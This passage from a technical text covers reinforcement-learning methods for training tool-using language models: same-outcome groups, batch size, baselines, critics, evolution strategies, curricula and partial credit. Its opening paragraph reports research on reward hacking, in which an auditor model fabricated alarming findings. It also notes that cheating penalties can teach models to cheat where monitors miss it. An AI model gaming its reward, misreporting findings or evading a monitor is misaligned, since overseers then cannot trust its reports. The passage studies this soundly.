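A model can also raise its score by exploiting the check itself, which is called reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scoring highly without solving the task in the intended way. Rosu and Wang encountered it in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where they trained a model to question other models and uncover problematic behaviour. They tried one reward for how concerning the findings were and another for correctly identifying a behaviour they had planted. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

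Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with no planted behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. Adding a monitor that penalises detected cheating is less reliable. Hu and colleagues point out that it can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, because undetected cheating is then correlated with success.

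## Choosing the batch size, the baseline and the critic

A trainer can reduce the noise in the gradient with a larger batch, a better baseline or a critic that predicts the final reward. All three take computation, and a short trial with the starting model helps the trainer decide which of them a long run needs.

### Counting the groups that teach nothing

GRPO gets no outcome signal from a same-outcome group, in which all rollouts succeed or all fail. If each of $G$ independent rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

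$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The values for 95% and 99% are the same as for 5% and 1%, because a group can also provide no training signal when the question is too easy.

A model's average success rate predicts this share poorly. If the model solves half of the questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its average is 50%, but in 66% of its groups of eight, the answers are all right or all wrong. Sampling a group for each of a few hundred questions and counting the groups with mixed results is more reliable. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines this quantity as the fraction of questions whose rewards vary within the group.

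*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) reports outcomes for a seven-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a rollout takes up to 30 steps. Of 100 groups of eight rollouts, 25 failed completely, 14 succeeded completely and 61 were mixed. A single success rate across all groups could not produce these counts, because a rate of 16% would explain the 25 failed groups but would almost never produce a group with eight successes.

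The share also changes during training. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained two small models to call tools and found that only about 20% of questions gave any signal. If a model solved a question in every rollout, the probability that it would do so again in the next pass through the data was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn ones. They therefore skip questions that were solved in every rollout in the last one or two passes, which avoids both the rollouts and the update for those questions.

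### Dropping and replacing same-outcome groups

Groups whose rollouts all have the same outcome shorten the average gradient. If 39% of the rollouts in a batch have an advantage of zero and the trainer divides by the total number of rollouts, the gradient is 61% as long as it would be with mixed groups alone. The division shrinks signal and noise equally, so removing same-outcome groups after sampling mainly acts like raising the learning rate, and optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel even that effect. Zhai and Wang credit the removal with a better signal-to-noise ratio, but its definite benefit is that the update takes less compute.

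Replacing the groups reduces the noise because the batch then contains more mixed groups, but it also requires more rollouts, so the effect is similar to using a larger batch. At a mixed share of 61%, filling 64 places takes about 105 groups on average, and the result is roughly as informative as an ordinary batch of 105 groups.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries with tools, draws twelve candidate questions for each place in the batch and samples 16 rollouts per question, or 192 per place. The trainer scores the rollouts before the more compute-intensive parts of the update and leaves a place empty if no mixed group is available. Drawing twelve candidates makes sense when mixed groups are very rare, but when 61% of groups are mixed, fewer than two candidates per place would be enough. The extra sampling adds generation time, which grew almost in proportion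 to the number of rollouts in the robot-control experiments in *Prism-GRPO* (2026).

Zhai and Wang's method compares the action sequences of a group's eight rollouts after ten steps. If they are nearly identical, it ends the group early and drops it from the update. On the 100 recorded groups, this rule stopped 21, of which 17 were same-outcome groups, and reduced the number of generated tokens by 14%. In full training runs with four random seeds, it shortened training by 10.7%. The four mixed groups it stopped by mistake all began by searching drawers one after another, so such a rule can remove training on a particular kind of task.

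The pipeline determines whether saving on rollouts or on updates matters more. Rollouts took about 95% of the time in Zhai and Wang's experiments, whereas Liu, Qian and colleagues found that updates could take three to five times as much computation as rollouts.

### What a larger batch can and cannot repair

Even a batch full of mixed groups gives only an estimate of the true gradient. A useful measure of its quality is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, predict this cosine from two properties of an estimator. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine between its average and the true gradient $g$. Its noise scale is

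$$\nu = \frac{V}{\lVert \mathbb{E}\,\hat g \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimate from one rollout and $V$ its variance. A batch of $B$ rollouts has a signal-to-noise ratio of $B/\nu$, so the noise scale is the batch size at which signal and noise are equal. The expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The table applies the formula to two invented estimators. The first points in the correct direction on average but is very noisy ($c=1$, $\nu=4{,}000$), and the second is less noisy but biased ($c=0.8$, $\nu=500$).

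| Batch size | Noisy, unbiased | Less noisy, biased |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Quadrupling the batch size roughly doubles the cosine when the batch is far below the noise scale, but extra rollouts add little when it is far above. The biased estimator's cosine cannot exceed 0.8, and the unbiased estimator's cosine is higher once the batch size passes about 5,700.

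A larger batch also cannot correct a reward that favours guessing, because the cosine measures only agreement with that reward's own gradient.

A trainer can estimate the noise scale $\nu$ by computing gradients at two batch sizes $B$ without changing the model, because the gradient's average squared length is proportional to $1+\nu/B$. If quadrupling the batch size cuts the squared length to about a quarter, noise dominates. If the length hardly changes, the smaller batch is already well above the noise scale. By the formula of Motwani and colleagues, a batch four times the noise scale achieves 80% of the guaranteed improvement of a noise-free update. The alignment is much harder to measure. Wei and colleagues needed about two million rollouts for each reference gradient, which was feasible only because they used small simulated control tasks.

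With $c$ and $\nu$ estimated from batches of 65,536 rollouts, the formula predicted the cosine at six smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 on one of those tasks and 0.015 on the other.

### Baselines that change during the rollout

A baseline may change during the rollout without biasing the gradient, as long as it does not depend on the action it is used to judge. How much noise it removes depends on the success rate. If the length of a rollout's gradient term is unrelated to its outcome, the noise is roughly proportional to the average squared weight,

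$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2.$$

At a success rate of 90%, a baseline of 0.9 lowers the mean squared weight of a rollout from 0.90 to 0.09. At 10%, the best baseline lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.09, since most rollouts already have a weight of zero. The effect can be far larger when rewards are high but vary little. In one control task, Wei and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with the group mean as the baseline.

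GRPO's group mean includes the reward of the rollout being judged, so it is not independent of that rollout. Before any division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the average gradient by $1-1/G$, which makes it one eighth shorter for groups of eight but leaves its direction unchanged.

The larger weakness is that the group mean stays the same at every step, even after the model has found both bridge years. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, replace it with a baseline for each token position $t$:

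$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i R_i W_{i,t}}{\sum_i W_{i,t}}.$$

The weight $W_{i,t}$ is the sum of the squared gradient lengths of all tokens in rollout $i$ up to position $t$. Rollouts with long gradients contribute more noise, so the baseline moves closer to their rewards. Suppose a successful rollout (reward 1) has a weight of 10 and a failed one (reward 0) has a weight of 30. The weighted baseline is 0.25, while the unweighted mean is 0.5. Using the weighted baseline reduces the weighted squared error from 10 to 7.5.

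Computing the true gradient length for every token would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues approximate its square from the model's output probabilities as $1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $y_t$ is the chosen token and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The value is 0 if the model was certain to choose the token, and 0.5 if it chose between two equally probable tokens.

The baseline is optimal only under several approximations. The exact formula includes products of the gradients of different tokens, which Li and colleagues replace by assuming that gradients within a rollout point in similar directions. They also assume that rollouts on the same question will accumulate similar amounts of gradient in the future. This assumption fits poorly with their own measurements, in which rollouts with small early totals sometimes overtook the others later. The baseline also has the same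 value for all rollouts at a given position, so it can't distinguish a rollout that has found both bridge years from one that has found neither.

It still helped in practice. Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing Python over at most five turns. The table gives the best score during training, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
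|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.5% | 27.6% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| SimpleTIR, which removes invalid rollouts | 26.7% | 37.9% | 71.3% | 82.3% |
| Optimal token baseline | 28.1% | 41.5% | 79.5% | 84.7% |

Groups of four rollouts with the new baseline performed about as well as groups of 32 and used 68% fewer tokens. However, SimpleTIR's filter achieved much of the gain over GRPO, so part of GRPO's difficulty came from malformed rollouts. Li and colleagues left search tasks for future work.

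### How a critic gives credit to individual steps

A critic can follow the progress of a single rollout because it reads the history. Let $V(h_t)$ be its estimate of the final reward before step $t$. When the only reward comes at the end, the change in the estimate caused by a step is

$$\delta_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

and at the last step the actual reward $R$ replaces $V(h_{t+1})$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines these changes into an advantage:

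$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage depends on later events. At $\lambda=1$ the sum reduces to $R - V(h_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda=0$ the critic's next estimate replaces the actual outcome $R$. Using an estimate in this way is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the bridge model finds both years, subtracts correctly and then writes "45" instead of "54". With plausible estimates from a critic, the advantages are:

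| Step | $V$ before the step | $\delta$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the Brooklyn Bridge | 0.25 | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Search for the Golden Gate Bridge | 0.45 | +0.35 | −0.45 | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Subtract | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.80 | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| Answer "45" | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With bootstrapping, the good searches can get positive credit even though the rollout failed. At $\lambda=1$, they get a negative advantage in this rollout, and only successful rollouts with the same searches correct it.

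Bootstrapping is harmful when the critic is wrong. Suppose the model instead misreads 1937 as 1933 and sends 1933 − 1883 to the calculator. Its chance of success drops to almost zero, but an inaccurate critic might raise its estimate from 0.80 to 0.90. At $\lambda=0$, the misreading then gets +0.10 and the faithful report of the calculator's result gets −0.90. This happens in every such rollout, so a larger batch only makes the wrong credit more consistent. At $\lambda=1$, the misreading gets −0.80, because its credit is the final score of 0 minus the critic's earlier estimate of 0.80.

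Language models usually apply GAE to tokens, which makes a fixed $\lambda$ risky. With $\lambda=0.95$ and 1,000 tokens, the actual outcome has practically no weight at the start of the rollout. Wei and colleagues use a rule from an earlier method, VAPO, that adjusts $\lambda$ to the number of tokens $H$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

In a long rollout, the actual outcome then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token. This weight is almost zero for $\alpha=0.1$, 14% for $\alpha=0.5$ and 51% for $\alpha=1.5$, so training with a small $\alpha$ relies heavily on the critic.

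### Critics that know the answer

The critic is discarded after training, so it can take inputs that the policy lacks. *Le Critique* (2026) lists several such inputs, including correct answers, scoring rubrics, hidden states of the environment, and the other rollouts in the group with their rewards. The policy's inputs and the objective stay the same. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) also gives the critic privileged information to improve its estimates.

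Such a baseline adds no bias if the extra information is independent of the current action given the history. The correct answer to the question meets this condition, but the rollout's final score does not. A critic given that score could predict it perfectly, and every advantage at $\lambda=1$ would be zero.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) points out that the question already determines the correct answer, so an ideal critic would not need to see it. Seeing the answer makes prediction easier for a critic of limited ability. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, showing the critic the answer made the training reward rise faster, but the score on new problems peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting to a small set of questions.

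A critic that predicts outcomes better does not always produce a better policy. Wei and colleagues compared a critic that saw the reference answer and a solution with one that saw only the policy's input. At the last token, the better-informed critic explained 97% of the variation in outcomes and the other 53%, but near the beginning of the response they were almost equally accurate. The policies trained with them differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on held-out problems at every batch size. This may be because knowing the answer helps the critic most at the end, when few decisions remain. *Le Critique* reports consistent gains from critics given privileged information, so the benefit may depend on the task and the kind of information.

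### Over 1,200 runs with and without a critic

Most comparisons of GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, test one batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size, the reliance on the critic and the task across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same update rule and the same number of rollouts per update.

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal |
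|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Swing up a pendulum; make a simulated cheetah run | Solve problems in one response | Complete tasks with shell commands |
| Policy | Small neural network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128, 512 and 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

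PPO generally led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. The next table shows the smallest batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead of PPO. Entries marked "tie" instead show the smallest batch size from which PPO no longer led. One method counts as ahead if the difference exceeds two standard errors.

| Task | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
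| Pendulum, 25 actions | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | 65,536 | tie, 65,536 | tie, 65,536 |
| Cheetah, 5 actions | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Cheetah, 25 actions | 4,096 | tie, 16,384 | PPO stayed ahead |
| Cheetah, 200 actions | tie, 256 | PPO stayed ahead | PPO stayed ahead |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | tie, 1,024 | tie, 256 |
| Terminal | not tested | tie, 2,048 | tie, 2,048 |

Heavy reliance on the critic lost its advantage first, which is expected if it lowers both noise and alignment. Gradient measurements on the cheetah task support this explanation. PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every measured checkpoint, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with five actions to 4,032 with 200, and from 13 to 533 on the pendulum. On the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$ performed almost exactly as well as PPO with $\alpha=1.5$, so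 using the critic only as a baseline gave about the same benefit as light bootstrapping.

In mathematics, the best PPO variant led by 2.7 percentage points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At 1,024, GRPO scored 48.3% and the PPO variants 46.3% to 48.1%. The terminal results, averaged over two test sets, showed a larger early lead:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
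|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

The terminal results are the closest to ordinary tool use, but they come from a single training seed. Their standard errors, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, measure variation across eight test passes with the same trained model, not how much a second training run would differ. PPO led in all four comparisons at the smaller batch sizes, which makes pure luck less likely. However, both PPO variants at each size were compared with the same GRPO run, so a bad GRPO run would have affected both comparisons.

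PPO also trained on a greater variety of tasks, which may explain part of its lead. It needs only one rollout per task, while GRPO used 16 to form a group. At a batch size of 128, GRPO therefore trained on at most 1,600 different tasks in 200 updates, while PPO drew 25,600 times from a set of 14,101 tasks. Wei and colleagues checked how group size affects gradient direction in mathematics and control and found groups of 16 close to the best choice for GRPO, but they did not check this for the terminal tasks.

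The critic was worth its computation when the compute budget was small. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. Pretraining the critic took about 50 more hours, shared by all PPO runs, but PPO used less than half as much GPU time as GRPO even with all 50 included. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The estimates exclude the processors that ran the terminal environments. Their use grew with the batch size, so counting it would favour whichever method needed fewer rollouts.

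It seems reasonable to start with a lightly bootstrapped critic when rollouts are long or compute-intensive and the batch is well below the noise scale, and to use GRPO when large batches are feasible. The exact crossover points probably won't carry over to other models. The mathematics and terminal tasks differ in more than length, and Wei and colleagues tried only one starting model for each.

### Evolution strategies: changing the weights instead of the actions

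Evolution strategies replace the policy gradient altogether. They add random changes to the model's weights, run the changed models, and move the original weights towards the changes that scored well. With $G$ random perturbations $\epsilon_i$ and normalized scores $\hat R_i$, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{a}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat R_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $a$ sets the step size. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, apply this method to tool-using models and gradually shrink the perturbations during training.

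A policy gradient multiplies the final score by a sum with one term per step, and the variance of that sum can grow linearly with the number of steps. An evolution strategy multiplies the score by a single perturbation that stays fixed for the whole rollout, so this source of variance does not grow with the number of steps. The score is still random, and successes still become rarer in long tasks. If every perturbed model gets the same score, the update is zero, as it is for a policy gradient when every rollout in a group has the same outcome.

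The method also adds noise because it tries only a few of the possible changes to the weights. Even if the scores were measured perfectly and the reward were linear in the weights, 32 random directions in a four-billion-parameter model would give an expected cosine of only about 0.0001 with the true gradient. Training still works, which suggests that many different changes near a pretrained model's weights can be useful. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such changes are more common around stronger models. Doubling the population from 8 to 16 raised a four-billion-parameter model's success rate on long puzzles from 3% to 23%, but left a nine-billion-parameter model at 30%.

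The methods were compared on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The model fills at most one cell per step and receives a reward only for a complete solution.

| Method | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, better of two sampling settings | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Evolution strategy, fixed perturbation size | 85.4% | 55.2% | 42.7% |
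| Evolution strategy, shrinking perturbations | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

The advantage on the longest puzzles fits the variance argument, but the evidence is weak. The test set for each length had 32 puzzles, so the lead of 12.5 percentage points over GRPO is four puzzles, and most of it disappears when the perturbation size is fixed. The reported variation again comes from repeating the tests, not the training. Longer puzzles are also harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

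Zheng and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse to a critic that never learned to predict the sparse final reward. Wei and colleagues pretrained their critic on rollouts from the starting model and gave it the grading tests, which may explain why PPO did well on their much longer terminal tasks.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy outperformed GRPO on two tool-using tasks. After training on 400 mathematics problems with a Python tool, the model solved 76.8% of held-out problems with the evolution strategy and 68.8% with GRPO, up from 63.0% before training. On questions about document images, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 52.5% with the evolution strategy and 48.0% with GRPO. GRPO made only one pass through the mathematics problems, so these results may not show what it could achieve in a longer run.

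The clearest benefit of an evolution strategy is that it saves memory, because it needs no backward pass through the network. Training the four-billion-parameter model took 8.4 gigabytes, the same as running it, compared with 58.9 for GRPO and 89.4 for PPO. However, the evolution strategy needs more rollouts. On Sudoku, it used 1,024 per update instead of GRPO's 256, although the total computation was similar and the training time shorter. The method is therefore attractive when the environment is a fast simulation and GPU memory is scarce, but a poor choice when each rollout calls a paid service or has irreversible effects.

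## Staging difficulty and giving partial credit

Larger batches and better baselines help little when every rollout in a group fails, because GRPO computes advantages from reward differences within the group, and equal rewards make them all zero. A trainer can get more signal from final outcomes by starting with shorter tasks, which the model sometimes completes, or by giving partial credit for how much of the required result the model achieved. Neither approach requires judging individual steps.

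### Short chains before long ones

Motwani and colleagues built long tasks by linking school mathematics questions from GSM8K. In one example, the model must first work out what Weng earns by babysitting for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and the model must find how much more money she needs. James then writes a letter with one page for each dollar Betty needs to two friends twice a week, and the model must find how many pages he writes in a year. The three answers are 10, 5 and 1,040, and the checker tests only the last. A program inserts each answer into the next question and recomputes the result, so the chains need no new labels.

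Training started with 200 updates on single questions, then 200 on chains of two questions, and so on up to chains of five. Each later stage began from the previous stage's best checkpoint. Three controls used the same total computation but trained only on single questions, only on chains of five, or on a random mix of all five lengths. The table gives accuracy by chain length.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
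|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Staged, up to two | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Staged, up to three | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| Staged, up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

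Training only on chains of five failed because successes were too rare. Training in stages on chains of up to four raised accuracy on chains of five to 9.2% before the model had trained on any of that length. At that accuracy, at least 21% of groups contain only failures, down from at least 56% before those stages.

Most of the gain came in the early stages. The last two stages together raised accuracy on chains of five by only 1.2 percentage points, or four of the 336 test chains. The skills also transferred somewhat to AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single questions.

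Long examples are often expensive to collect, so Motwani and colleagues also tried using fewer of them. With half as many chains of four and more short ones, accuracy on chains of four was 16.1% instead of 16.6%, but training took 24% more tokens.

### What the exponential saving assumes

Motwani and colleagues prove that staging can reduce the required number of rollouts from exponential to polynomial in the length of the chain. In the proof, the trainer adds one step at a time and moves on only when the model almost always gets the new step right. To complete fifty steps half the time, the model must get each step right about 98.6% of the time. By their formula, each stage then needs at most about 70 rollouts per batch to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Training directly on all fifty steps, with each step right 70% of the time, needs about 56 million rollouts per batch to reach the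 same ratio.

The proof assumes that each depth in the chain has its own parameters, apart from one shared basic skill, and that the model does not forget earlier steps. It also assumes that the gradient does not shrink too fast as the model nears perfect accuracy on a step. The experiment did not follow the proof's rule for moving to longer chains, since it introduced chains of three when the model solved only 56% of chains of two.

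The theory also doesn't explain the result of training on a random mix of lengths. It predicts that mixing lengths slows training by a factor of about the number of lengths, but the model was much worse after the mixed run than before it. Unstable training or unsuitable settings may have caused this, so the run is weak evidence that the order of lengths matters.

Staging also uses information that direct training lacks. To train on the first three steps alone, the trainer needs a checkable answer after step three. A trainer with such answers for every length could also reward each correct step, and Motwani and colleagues derive the same polynomial scaling for that method.

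The experiments used no tools, but the construction suits lookups and calculations. A trainer could first ask when the Brooklyn Bridge opened, then how many years later the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and then use that number in a third question. The theory is less relevant when the model can repair a bad search with another one.

### Raising the step limit during training

Many tool tasks have no shorter version with its own answer, so several methods keep the same tasks and gradually raise the number of steps the model may take. A low limit saves computation and ends unproductive attempts early, but it also cuts off attempts that would have succeeded with more steps, and these are treated as failures.

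Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained search agents with different limits on the number of turns. With a limit of ten, the reward rose quickly and then collapsed. With five, training was more stable but levelled off. Raising the limit in stages gave a higher final reward. Across five environments, their seven-billion-parameter model scored 2 to 6.5 points higher with the staged limit than with ordinary training. Some of these gains amount to very few tasks. For example, the rise from 22% to 26% on website tasks is two more tasks out of 50.

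Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, found a similar pattern when they trained a web agent to imitate its own successful rollouts. Before training, the agent succeeded 55.8% of the time on 427 tasks on real websites. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2%, and a limit that grew from 10 to 30 raised it to 64.8%. In a smaller experiment with a limit of 20, the agent at first learned to go back or click random links because these actions appeared in successful rollouts, the same kind of noisy credit that spreads unnecessary searches.

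A later comparison by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Elastic Horizon* gives less consistent support. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on AppWorld, where the model operates simulated everyday apps, and on BFCL-V3. The table shows mean success rates and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Step limit | AppWorld | BFCL-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% ± 2.1 | 66.9% ± 1.8 |
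| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% ± 3.1 | 60.4% ± 4.5 |
| Linear growth from 10 to 50 | 36.2% ± 2.5 | 69.1% ± 2.2 |
| Jumps from 15 to 20, 30 and 50 | 37.3% ± 2.9 | 55.8% ± 3.7 |
| Adjusted to successful rollouts | 39.5% ± 2.4 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |

Both growing limits beat the fixed ones on AppWorld, but the one that grew in jumps had the worst result on BFCL-V3. The adjusted limit moves gradually towards a target ten steps above the 90th percentile of the lengths of recent successful runs, so it can also shrink. It had the highest mean on both benchmarks, but its performance depends heavily on the ten-step margin. On AppWorld, it scored 12% with a margin of 5 steps, 26% with 15 and 33% with 20.

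The comparison also does not show that the limit needs to grow. When Zhang and colleagues tried many fixed limits on AppWorld, the reward stopped improving at around 30 steps, but the table has no fixed limit between 15 and 50. A well-chosen fixed limit might therefore work as well as a growing one. The lengths of successful rollouts are a useful guide to choosing it. Midway through one AppWorld run, half of the successes took more than 14 steps, so a limit of 15 would have turned nearly half of them into failures.

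*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit to 75 turns during training for a research agent that works with text and images. A run that allowed 75 turns from the start deteriorated. The recipe also used guidance from a stronger model early in training and a procedure for restoring exploration when it was lost, so the growing limit accounts for only part of its success.

### Scoring part of the required result

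Partial credit leaves the task unchanged and scores its end state in more detail. WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives partial credit for a purchase, and *VH-GPO* (2026) states the score as $q\,m/n$, where $n$ is the number of requirements, $m$ is the number that the product meets, and $q$ adjusts for the type of product. Each requested attribute, each requested option, and the price limit count as one requirement each. If a customer wants a light, waterproof jacket in blue, size M, for under $80, a jacket that meets every requirement except the size gets 4/5 when $q$ is 1.

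Partial credit can create differences in reward within a group of failed rollouts. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to recover from faults, gives a failed rollout 0.3 times the share of required actions it completed. Without this partial credit, 38% of training tasks would have had no variation in reward.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo that limit, as it does with penalties for wrong answers. A single score of 0.3 among seven zeros gets the same advantage as a complete success would in its place. Tai and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean of the other rollouts without dividing by the standard deviation. *VH-GPO* uses WebShop's partial score for evaluation but rewards only perfect purchases in training.

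Partial credit also adds little if most rollouts get the same partial score. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), 80% of the attempts at hanging up tools scored exactly one third. A trainer should check how often the score varies within a group before relying on partial credit.

### Which steps should receive the credit

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested ways to score the end state and to distribute the resulting credit. They used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where a customer-service agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders in a database. For each random seed, they collected 48 rollouts from a 14-billion-parameter model and trained separate copies of the model on that batch, each with a single policy update. The partial score depended on how many database fields ended with the correct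 value.

The last column shows the share of required database changes that each model made correctly on new tasks.

| Reward | Credit for a rollout with advantage $A$ | Correct changes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 52.2% |
| 1 or 0 | $A$ to every step | 48.4% |
| Partial score | $A$ to every step | 56.3% |
| Partial score rounded to 0, ½ or 1 | $A$ to every step | 56.0% |
| Partial score | $A$ divided among steps that made progress | 51.0% |
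| Partial score | The same shares, given to random steps | 51.3% |

Partial credit beat the binary reward by 7.9 points, and partial credit with only three levels kept nearly all of that lead. About 90% of groups had some variation in their scores under partial credit, compared with 65% under the binary reward. The random version has four seeds and the others have five.

Concentrating the credit on steps that made progress removed the gain. In all five seeds, this version scored lower than the one that spread credit uniformly, and the share of fully solved tasks fell from 40.3% to 34.0%. Concentrating credit on random steps worked about equally well, so knowing where progress occurred did not help.

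Zhou and colleagues propose coverage as the reason. To exchange an item, the agent must look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and then write the exchange to the database. The lookups don't change the database, so in 98% of rollouts all measured progress occurred at a single step, the final write. But success took five to eight tool calls, and in every successful rollout the final write used values that earlier lookups had returned. Dividing credit by measured progress therefore gives credit to the write but none to the lookups it depends on.

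The paper measures this mismatch with the ratio $V_d = k/C$, where $C$ is the number of necessary steps and $k$ is the number of those whose correctness the checker reveals. Here the ratio is about 0.15. A simulation with a chain of dependent choices varied the ratio while keeping the total credit equal. Uniform credit led by 0.43 when the checker revealed only the final result, and targeted credit led by 0.36 when it revealed every necessary step. The two methods tied at a ratio of about 0.81, and for other chain lengths the tie fell between 0.75 and 0.91.

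This crossover did not appear in the real eight-billion-parameter model. When the researchers supplied extra labels to raise its ratio, concentrated credit still did no better than uniform credit. So the value 0.81 describes the simulation and is not yet a rule for choosing a training method.

Concentrated credit also did worse than uniform credit on BFCL-V3, where the checker inspects the state after every user turn and reveals about two of the five or six necessary calls. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, crediting only those calls lowered success by 3.6 points compared with uniform credit, and crediting random steps instead lowered it by 3.4. With ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-calling model from the Llama family, success fell by 4.8 points over 32 seeds, with a drop in 29 of them.

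### Separating coverage from the amount of credit

Updating every version once on the same rollouts keeps differences in data from affecting the comparison. But a single update does not show whether a small early advantage would grow or disappear over hundreds of updates in which each version collects its own rollouts.

The τ²-bench scores are also noisy. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of the trained models, the scores changed by −4.2 to +15.9 points. They therefore tested competing versions in the same session, which removes shared disturbances but not the randomness of individual rollouts. The claim that binary rewards harm the model is especially uncertain. Four of the five seeds fell below the untrained model, but a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09. The comparison of random with progress-based credit has a 95% interval from −7 to +10 points, so targeting credit could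 still have a sizeable benefit.

Another problem is that the uniform version assigns more total credit. With six steps, it gives $A$ to each, or $6A$ in total, while the concentrated versions divide a single $A$. Gradient clipping partly corrects this by shortening any gradient that exceeds a set limit to that limit, without changing its direction. Every version reached the limit in every recorded pass through the data, so the clipped gradients had equal lengths. On τ²-bench, the uniform and progress-based updates also changed the model's output probabilities by similar amounts.

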